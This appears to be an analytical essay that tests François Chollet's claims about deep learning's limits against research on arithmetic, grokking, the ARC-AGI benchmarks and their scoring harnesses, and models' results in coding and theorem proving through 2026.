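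Researchers who helped small networks keep track of digit positions got very different results from Chollet's. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), networks trained on sums of up to five digits got every sum of that length right. With one common way of encoding each digit's position, their accuracy was at most 3.1% on six-digit sums and zero on longer ones. With another, it reached 98.3% on 15-digit sums. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish, Bansal and colleagues wrote the numbers backwards and labelled each digit with its place in its own number, so that units matched units and tens matched tens. After one day of training on a single graphics processor, with numbers of up to 20 digits, their networks reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (2024) reports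 that a network working from right to left made no errors on numbers of up to a thousand digits.

These networks are also chains of continuous transformations with weights set by gradient descent, so Chollet's explanation is wrong as he states it. The problem is how ordinary language models receive and write numbers. GPT-5, for example, processes digits in groups of three, and Bie and colleagues found it more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. A weaker form of Chollet's point still holds, because someone who knew the rule had arranged things so that these networks could learn it, as with the network whose units squared their inputs. The networks trained on the most text had not learned a reliable method on their own.

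Multiplication is harder for language models. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that leading models did poorly on multiplication and division unless they reasoned at length, using up to 30,000 tokens on one calculation. A small network that received each number as a single token, made from the binary digits a computer would use, learned both operations almost perfectly. The weakness matters less in everyday use than it did because commercial models have improved and often use a tool for large calculations, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?*, but these models still make mistakes.

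### A network that learned clock arithmetic

High accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses an exact method. For one small kind of sum, though, researchers have examined a network's internal workings and found that it does.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of operations such as modular addition, leaving some entries out. Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts again after 113. The networks first memorised the entries they were given and did no better than chance on the rest. When training continued long after that, accuracy on the missing entries rose to 100% in some cases. The researchers called this delayed learning "grokking".

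Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network memorised these quickly, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the other pairs right. It adds two numbers a and b as follows:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, so that a becomes the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k.
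2. It combines the two positions with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, which gives the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of k at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

One circle would not be enough, because with k = 1 the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. With all five counted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. The network's accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and its performance improved slightly when they removed everything else.

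The method also formed gradually, while the network was still relying on memorised answers. A penalty on large weights then removed the memorised part, which produced the apparent jump. Without any such pressure towards simpler solutions, the network did not grok. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks do not always learn the same version of the method. Training settings can change which circuit they learn. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar behaviour in a network that generates images of the answers.

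So gradient descent can turn a table of examples into a procedure for a discrete rule, though Chollet says such rules are a very poor fit for deep learning. The procedure is a rotation, one of the smooth movements he listed in 2017, and it gives exact answers because the network scores the right answer far above the others. But the experiment doesn't test his main worry. The training pairs, about 3,800 of them, cover the table densely, and every test pair uses the same 113 numbers. The network was never tested on a number outside that set, and it had no way to represent one.

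### Fifty thousand times larger

Chollet's strongest evidence is that, by his account, basic language models grew roughly 50,000-fold from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4.5 in 2025, while their scores on ARC-AGI-1, his set of coloured-grid puzzles, rose only from 0% to about 10%. He calls this a big warning sign that new ideas are needed.

The language models compare poorly on this test. They had read far more than any person, but the 2020 contest winner, a search program without a neural network, had already solved 20% of the tasks. ARC Prize later estimated that simply enumerating possible programs could have solved up to 50%.

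Chollet then generalises too far when he says scaling had brought no progress on sensitivity to wording either. Nezhurina and colleagues found that only the largest models did at all well on the Alice problem, and that those with fewer than 13 billion weights scored about as well as random guessing. He also tells readers that they would easily score above 95% on ARC-AGI-1, but the ordinary people whom LeGris and colleagues tested fell well short of that. They still scored far above 10%, but the gap is smaller than he describes.

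The format of the puzzles also makes them hard for language models. A model receives a grid as a long string of symbols, so cells that touch vertically may be dozens of symbols apart. This may cause some of the failures, just as the way models read digits causes some of their trouble with addition. The 50,000-fold comparison can't show whether the remaining obstacle is adapting to new rules or seeing the grid, because nobody has separated the two effects.

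### What o3 did differently

In December 2024 OpenAI showed o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, reports o3's results on 100 private puzzles at two levels of computing power.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens written for each puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
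| Puzzles solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost of each puzzle, Chollet's textbook | about $200 | over $20,000 |
| Cost of each puzzle, as ARC Prize lists it now | $26 | $4,560 |

The two sets of costs differ because OpenAI had no public price for this model, and ARC Prize has twice recalculated the cost using another model's price. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison recorded a third figure, $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each (Willison 2024). ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Whichever price applies, the second run used about 170 times as much computing as the first and had roughly half as many failures.

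Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The extra computing therefore went into more attempts of about the same length, and OpenAI did not explain how the system chose among them.

Chollet groups o3 with methods he calls test-time adaptation, in which a system does some of its reasoning or learning while it is solving the problem. One such method is search. In the puzzle where the answer is the most common shape, "keep the largest shape" fits the first two demonstrations but not the third. A solver that writes out its ideas can propose that rule, check it, reject it and try another. A network that has to produce the grid in one step cannot do this. The ideas a system searches through can be sentences, as in o3, or short programs that it runs on the demonstrations.

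The other kind is further training, in which the developer continues gradient descent on a trained network using the new puzzle's own demonstrations. If there are three demonstrations, the network can practise predicting each one from the other two, and rotated or recoloured copies provide more practice. The network then answers the test question, and the developer can discard the changed weights. Every leading entry in the 2024 ARC Prize contest used search, further training or both. A combination of many cheap entries reached 81% on the contest's private puzzles, so a high score did not require OpenAI's budget.

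### Whether the claim had changed

Chollet presented o3 as a vindication of his views. He called it a genuine breakthrough and said that nobody could have got these results by applying more computing power to GPT-4. In his view, earlier language models stored many programs but could not combine them into new ones. He thought o3 could, because it used a neural network to guide a search through possible chains of reasoning. He had recommended search guided by learning in 2017. He said o3 differed from his plan because it wrote its programs as English sentences, which a computer could not run and check, and because its training relied on reasoning written by human experts.

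The obvious reply is that o3 is a deep learning system. Gradient descent set its weights, and it produces its reasoning one token at a time, as GPT-3 did. In a 2017 post, Chollet wrote that reasoning was out of reach for deep learning models, however much data they were trained on. The third edition says that these models cannot write new programs "on their own" at the moment of use. A reader of the 2017 post would not have expected a neural network to solve three-quarters of a test designed to be hard for such networks, however long it ran.

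How much o3's high score counts against Chollet depends on how the model worked. He suggested a search like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, with a second model judging partial chains of thought, but he made clear that he was speculating. If a separate program ran the search, o3 was the kind of hybrid he had asked for. If a single network wrote out its thoughts, having learned in training which ones were useful, then much of the ability he credits to search lies in the network's weights.

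Chollet's geometric argument still holds for a single pass through a network, which has a fixed number of steps and a continuous path from input to output. It does not cover a model that reads its own output as it writes, because that model can take as many steps as it needs, and choosing a word is a discontinuous step. This difference also weakens the claim that o3 was a new kind of system, because every language model since GPT-3 has worked in this loop. The change was that training made the models better at using it.

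Further training is the more awkward case for Chollet. He had blamed the models' failures on curve fitting, yet he lists further training among the ways to adapt to novelty, and it is curve fitting by gradient descent on a handful of examples. The method's success suggests that freezing the weights caused much of the failure.

Some doubts concern the score rather than the argument. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not say how much this helped because it had not tested a version without that training. The model OpenAI released in April 2025 was also different from the one tested. o3 failed some puzzles that people find easy, and it later failed such puzzles more often on ARC-AGI-2. But recent reasoning models solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, so the first high score was not a fluke of one expensive run.

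### A difference of kind or of degree

Chollet distinguishes two things that people call reasoning. Solving 3x + 5 = 2 with a method learned at school means retrieving a template and filling in the numbers. A person who knows only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide, and has to work out the method for the first time, must put together a new program. He has compared the first kind to a studious pupil who does all the homework and gets fairly good marks, and the second to a clever pupil who ignores the lesson and improvises in the exam.

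One objection is that this comparison doesn't show that the two pupils are doing different kinds of thing. The clever one may have the same sort of mind with better abstractions, and the difference between them might be like the difference between GPT-4 and a later, larger model. Another part of the objection is that calling a network's successes retrieval and blending explains too much, since the same words could describe what a brain does.

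The 50,000-fold comparison is evidence against the simplest version of this, that size alone turns the first pupil into the second. The later scores are harder to interpret. Chollet describes ARC-AGI-1 as close to a yes-or-no test, on which a system without this ability scores near zero and one with it immediately scores very high. But o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, scored well above GPT-4o's 5% and well below o3, and o3 rose from 76% to 88% with more attempts. These results suggest that the ability comes in degrees. Chollet partly concedes this in his textbook, where he calls intuition and exact reasoning two ends of a spectrum and allows that a network could reason to some extent by embedding discrete programs in a continuous surface. He denies that this would ever be efficient, and the cost of running o3 was his best evidence.

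## 2025 and 2026: the later ARC-AGI tests, software and mathematics

In March 2025, three months after o3's high score, ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. It keeps the coloured grids and unstated rules of version 1, but the rules are more complex and a solver gets two tries at each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and that at least two of them solved it without training. Every puzzle can therefore be solved by some ordinary people, but this result doesn't show how many puzzles an average person would solve.

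ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest on Kaggle. Entries run without internet access, so they cannot call a commercial model, and prizewinners must publish their code. The 2025 winner, a team called NVARC, solved 24.03% of the hidden puzzles at a cost of about 20 cents per puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the results of 4 December 2026 put Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, first with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize.

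### Learning from one puzzle

NVARC built on the previous year's method of training a network further on each puzzle's demonstrations before it answers. It also trained beforehand on a large stock of artificial puzzles. Another 2025 entry, CompressARC by Liao and Gu, used no earlier training. It is a network of 76,000 weights that starts from random values, trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and gives one answer. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, the same share as the hand-written search program that won in 2020, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

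The network works by compression. Its loss measures the information needed to write down the puzzle's grids, so gradient descent steers it towards regularities that shorten the description. If the rule is "keep the most common shape", a description using the rule is shorter than a list of every output cell. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence also relied on shortest descriptions, but he expected a search through programs to find them. Liao and Gu instead used curve fitting, which he had blamed for deep learning's need for large amounts of data, and their network learned from about three examples. However, they built some of the puzzles' symmetries into it, and it failed on most of the puzzles.

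Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Cédric Colas, who had built robots and language-model agents that chose their own goals, took second place in the paper awards with Julien Pourcel. Their system has a language model write candidate programs for a puzzle, then trains the model further on records of its searches.

Commercial models improved through what Chollet and colleagues call refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it against the demonstrations and revises it. The company Poetiq added such a loop to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

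### Colours that nobody had mentioned

While checking another Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues found a sign that it had been trained on ARC material. Their software sends each puzzle to a model as rows of whole numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, however, the model described a target as "Green (3)" and a pattern as "Magenta (6)", which are the colours that ARC's display gives to those numbers. It could only have learned this pairing from ARC material.

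The hidden puzzles had stayed secret, so the model had not memorised their answers. Chollet and colleagues describe a subtler problem, which they call knowledge-dependent overfitting. If the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, a reasoning model trained on the public ones can adapt what it learned to the hidden ones. They could not tell whether developers had done this deliberately, or how much it had raised the score.

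The same doubt applies to the 91.25%, even though the contest's private set has never passed through a commercial company's servers. Entrants may train on the public puzzles and on as many imitations as they can generate. A high score therefore shows that a system can handle new rules from a family it has practised, much as Lake and Baroni's network handled new invented languages. This is far more than Chollet's 2017 account allowed for, but it is narrower than adapting to anything unfamiliar.

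### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which has a new format, on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade, turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out everything else by trying things. Later levels of a game are harder and recombine what the player learned in earlier ones.

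The games address two complaints about the earlier versions. Players must decide what to try in order to gather evidence, which the puzzle-setter used to supply, and they must also work out the goal. Developmental roboticists would still point out that a designer chose the goal, so the games do not test whether a system can set worthwhile goals of its own.

Scoring compares how many actions a system takes with how many people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games first. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to *Schema* (2026), the penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic and later levels carry more weight. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns a quarter of the credit,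 and one that takes three times as many earns a ninth.

Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5, and a system gets stuck on the fourth. The table leaves out some details of how the score is capped.

| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Credit | Credit × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 60 | stuck | 0 | 0 |
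| 5 | 80 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The system finished three of the five levels but scored 3.42 out of a possible 15, or 23%. A system that completed every level of every game using twice as many actions as people would score 25%. A system can therefore understand a fair amount and still score low on this test.

A score of 100% is also well above what a typical person gets. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. People lose credit on levels where they are slower than the baseline and get none for levels they leave unfinished.

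### From half a percent to a hundred

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize distinguishes two ways of running a model on the games. The first uses a standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. This harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second uses a provider adapter, which instead relies on the memory features that the model's developer supplies.

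| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | |

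Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which news reports often compare, come from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

### What the model was allowed to remember

OpenAI raised the harness question in July, after Sol's low score puzzled its engineers. Bigio and Sanders traced the score to two features of the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move from a list of past moves and a few short notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the window held at most 42 pictures, and the model could no longer see the evidence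 for a rule it had learned fifty moves earlier.

Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products were switched on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, and compaction replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. Sol also wrote only a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

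The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is shaky because the two scores may come from different sets of games. The 30.2% was about four times the previous record of 7.8%, which suggests that it comes from the hidden games, and Sol had scored higher on the public games than on the hidden ones under the same harness.

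Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if the settings and costs were reported. ARC Prize still kept its standard harness, because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies and because ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage with only the notes it decides to keep.

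ARC Prize tested Astra with the adapter and with the standard harness, and found that more reasoning effort could not make up for the lack of the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but only 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort. With the standard harness, more effort did not always raise the score, since Astra scored 35.2% at "none" and 17.5% at "low".

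The scores don't fully support Constantin's conclusion that the high score came from the harness. Sol, with the same kind of help, reached only 38.3% on games that were, if anything, easier, so both the model and its memory had to improve. The adapter also matches human conditions more closely, because the people in ARC Prize's tests had no notepad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

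### How the best entries play

Most of the strong systems write the rules of a game as a program. Suppose a player presses "right" and a blue square moves three cells, stopping beside a grey block. Two rules fit this: "right moves the square three cells" and "right slides the square until something grey stops it". The player then presses "down" with seven empty cells between the square and the nearest grey cell below. If the square moves seven cells, only the sliding rule still fits, and the test has taken one action.

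Once the program predicts the game correctly, a computer can use it to plan. With four keys there are about a million sequences of ten presses. The computer can try them all in the program without making a move in the real game, then play the shortest one that wins. This helps a great deal because only real moves count towards the score.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, describes one of the top-ranked open entries. It uses an open-weight Chinese language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on the contest's hardware. On ARC-AGI-3 it works as follows:

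1. The model proposes a rule and makes a few moves to test it.
2. It writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts into files.
3. When the conversation grows too long for the model's input, it starts afresh and reads the files.

The model's weights do not change in response to the test games, so during play it learns only through the text it reads and the files it writes. On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model separately write and test programs that turn the input grids into the outputs, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. The entry scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than one decisive idea.

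Other teams arrived at similar designs. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a single agent with a short set of instructions must attach a prediction to every batch of moves, so each batch is an experiment. This harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 95.35% from the same model with a harness that has it write and test a program for each game. If a game scored below 80, they replayed it at a higher setting and kept the better result, which inflates the average. Developers can also study the public games while they build a harness, so the hidden games are a better test.

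Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December, scoring 72.56% on private games without internet access. Its June entry, "The Duck", let a small open model write and run Python as it played. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model played worse when given handmade tools. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the board as an image as well as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) similarly argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning.

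### Models as programs?

Within a game, the 2026 entries follow Chollet's 2017 recommendations by assembling programs, using a trained network to guide the search, and reusing their routines. Frieder's agent saves scripts for later levels. When ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a small library for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what the game showed.

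In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program search with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's network, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, above NVARC's winning score from the year before. This is good evidence that program search and neural networks make different mistakes, which was the basis of Chollet's case for hybrids.

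But Chollet was wrong about where the programs would come from. He expected networks with built-in loops and other programming elements to be far more practical than systems that generate source code. The winning systems use a deep network trained by gradient descent to write ordinary Python, though he had thought such a network could not learn to program. The library also falls short of what he hoped for, because these agents' files serve one game at a time, and whatever carries over between games is stored in the network's weights.

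Astra's results are further evidence against the idea that explicit programs are essential. It scored 99.9% without a code execution environment. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which ARC Prize describes as compact symbolic models of the games. Chollet's supporters could call this shorthand a program, though critics could reply that only the network executed it.

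### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize says it had predicted that people would still use fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, because machines would need far more exploration. Efficiency had looked like the safest part of Chollet's argument, since he had complained from the beginning about how much experience deep learning needs.

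The result needs some qualification because the score counts moves and ignores thinking, so a system can deliberate for an hour before pressing a key without hurting its score. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed. With about ten minutes for each game, a person may well find it quicker to press a key and see what happens than to reason it out.

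People are still cheaper. Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of 55 games. ARC Prize puts the human cost at $12.78 for each game attempted, before the bonus, so Astra was about 27 times as expensive. The human cost falls to well under a tenth of a cent if one counts only the electricity a brain would use.

Like the earlier versions, the test also does not measure prior knowledge, which is part of Chollet's formula for intelligence. Astra needed less experience of the new games than people did, but it had trained on vastly more text than any person reads. Nobody has measured prior knowledge for either Astra or people, so it is not known whether Astra is more intelligent by his definition.

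### Writing software

The 2017 book argued that deep learning could not learn to program, whatever data it was trained on. Astra's maze library is a small but direct counterexample. The game was new to the model and had no written description, so the model had to work out the specification before it could write the code.

Results on larger software projects are more mixed. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a test that grades changes to real projects by whether a maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in November. A model that meets that standard about half the time can program, but someone still needs to check its work.

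The prediction failed as a forecast of what trained networks would do. One could defend it because a coding agent also runs and corrects its programs, which makes it the mixture of learning and search that Chollet had recommended. That defence works for the loop around the network, but the loop is simple software and would achieve nothing if the network could not write plausible code.

### Proving theorems

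Scientific reasoning was also on the 2017 list, and mathematics is the clearest place to check it because a proof is either right or wrong. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points joined by lines. According to the conjecture, any network in which no single line is the only link between two parts has a set of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. On a cube, the six faces form such a set because each of the twelve edges borders two faces. The hard cases are networks that can't be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing, because they have no ready-made faces.

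OpenAI mentioned the result to show how odd Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score was. The model had settled a decades-old problem but scored 7.8% on small puzzle games that members of the public could play.

Another case came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. For a table of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion such products. For the determinant, a standard shortcut reduces the work to a few thousand steps, because the minus signs make most of the terms cancel. The permanent has no minus signs, and the models proved that no comparable shortcut exists for it, meaning that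 the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Such a proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Both companies supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so a plausible argument with a gap would have failed the check. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described the two proofs on his blog that week. His colleague Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the year's most important result so far in computational complexity.

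It is hard to call this interpolation without making the word meaningless. The models may have recombined techniques already in the literature, but most human proofs do that too. The result also refutes the claim that reasoning is beyond deep learning models "no matter how much data" they have. Chollet's more hopeful forecast of 2017, that deep learning might one day assist with science and software, was more accurate.

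### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The models still fail at things people find simple. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built it from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so it shows where models fail but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average for those five fell to 86%. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. Small error rates add up over repeated tries, as they did for the robots that could put away one toy but not the whole roomful. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary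 benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't show how badly it can do.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text questions. This reverses Chollet's 2017 view that deep learning was good at perception but could not reason. The close variants also recall his point about altered riddles. The best models now answer most such variants correctly, but not yet as dependably as someone who understands the question would.

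### Chollet's present position

In the January 2026 report, Chollet and his co-authors wrote that current methods can reliably automate a task under two conditions: the training data must cover the field, and answers must be automatically checkable. Programming and mathematics meet both. They held that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way, and that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction". They thought closing the accuracy gap on the ARC puzzles was now a matter of engineering, but closing the efficiency gap needed new science.

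The two conditions explain the year's successes better than the 2017 argument does. They also lead to a testable prediction that models should do badly in fields with little training data. ARC-AGI-3 was such a field in March, when its games were new and every model scored below 1%. Within six months Astra had solved nearly all the hidden games, which ARC Prize had not published. A player's only feedback on a move is the next picture of the board and the current level number.

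The claim about efficiency has also held up poorly. Eight months after the report, Astra became more efficient than people, measured by number of moves, and the December winners of the ARC-AGI-2 contest worked within its tight limits on computing. Frieder's entry ran on four modest graphics cards for twelve hours and, by his account, needed no breakthrough. The remaining efficiency gap is mostly in money and energy.

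ARC Prize changed its tone in September. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, it called Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It declined to call Astra general intelligence because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. In December, according to Faisal, the organisation wrote that leading models could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had formalised them. It cited a proof by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

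ARC Prize now describes AI's shortfall as an "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test this, in the first quarter of 2027. The new target is hard to reconcile with Chollet's own criterion. In December 2024 he wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. Regular people can easily solve a coloured grid, but nearly everyone finds it hard to come up with an idea that nobody has had before. ARC Prize may find a form of invention that ordinary people can manage, such as making up a good game. If it does not, the fourth test will compare machines with exceptional people, a much higher standard than the one Chollet set in 2019.
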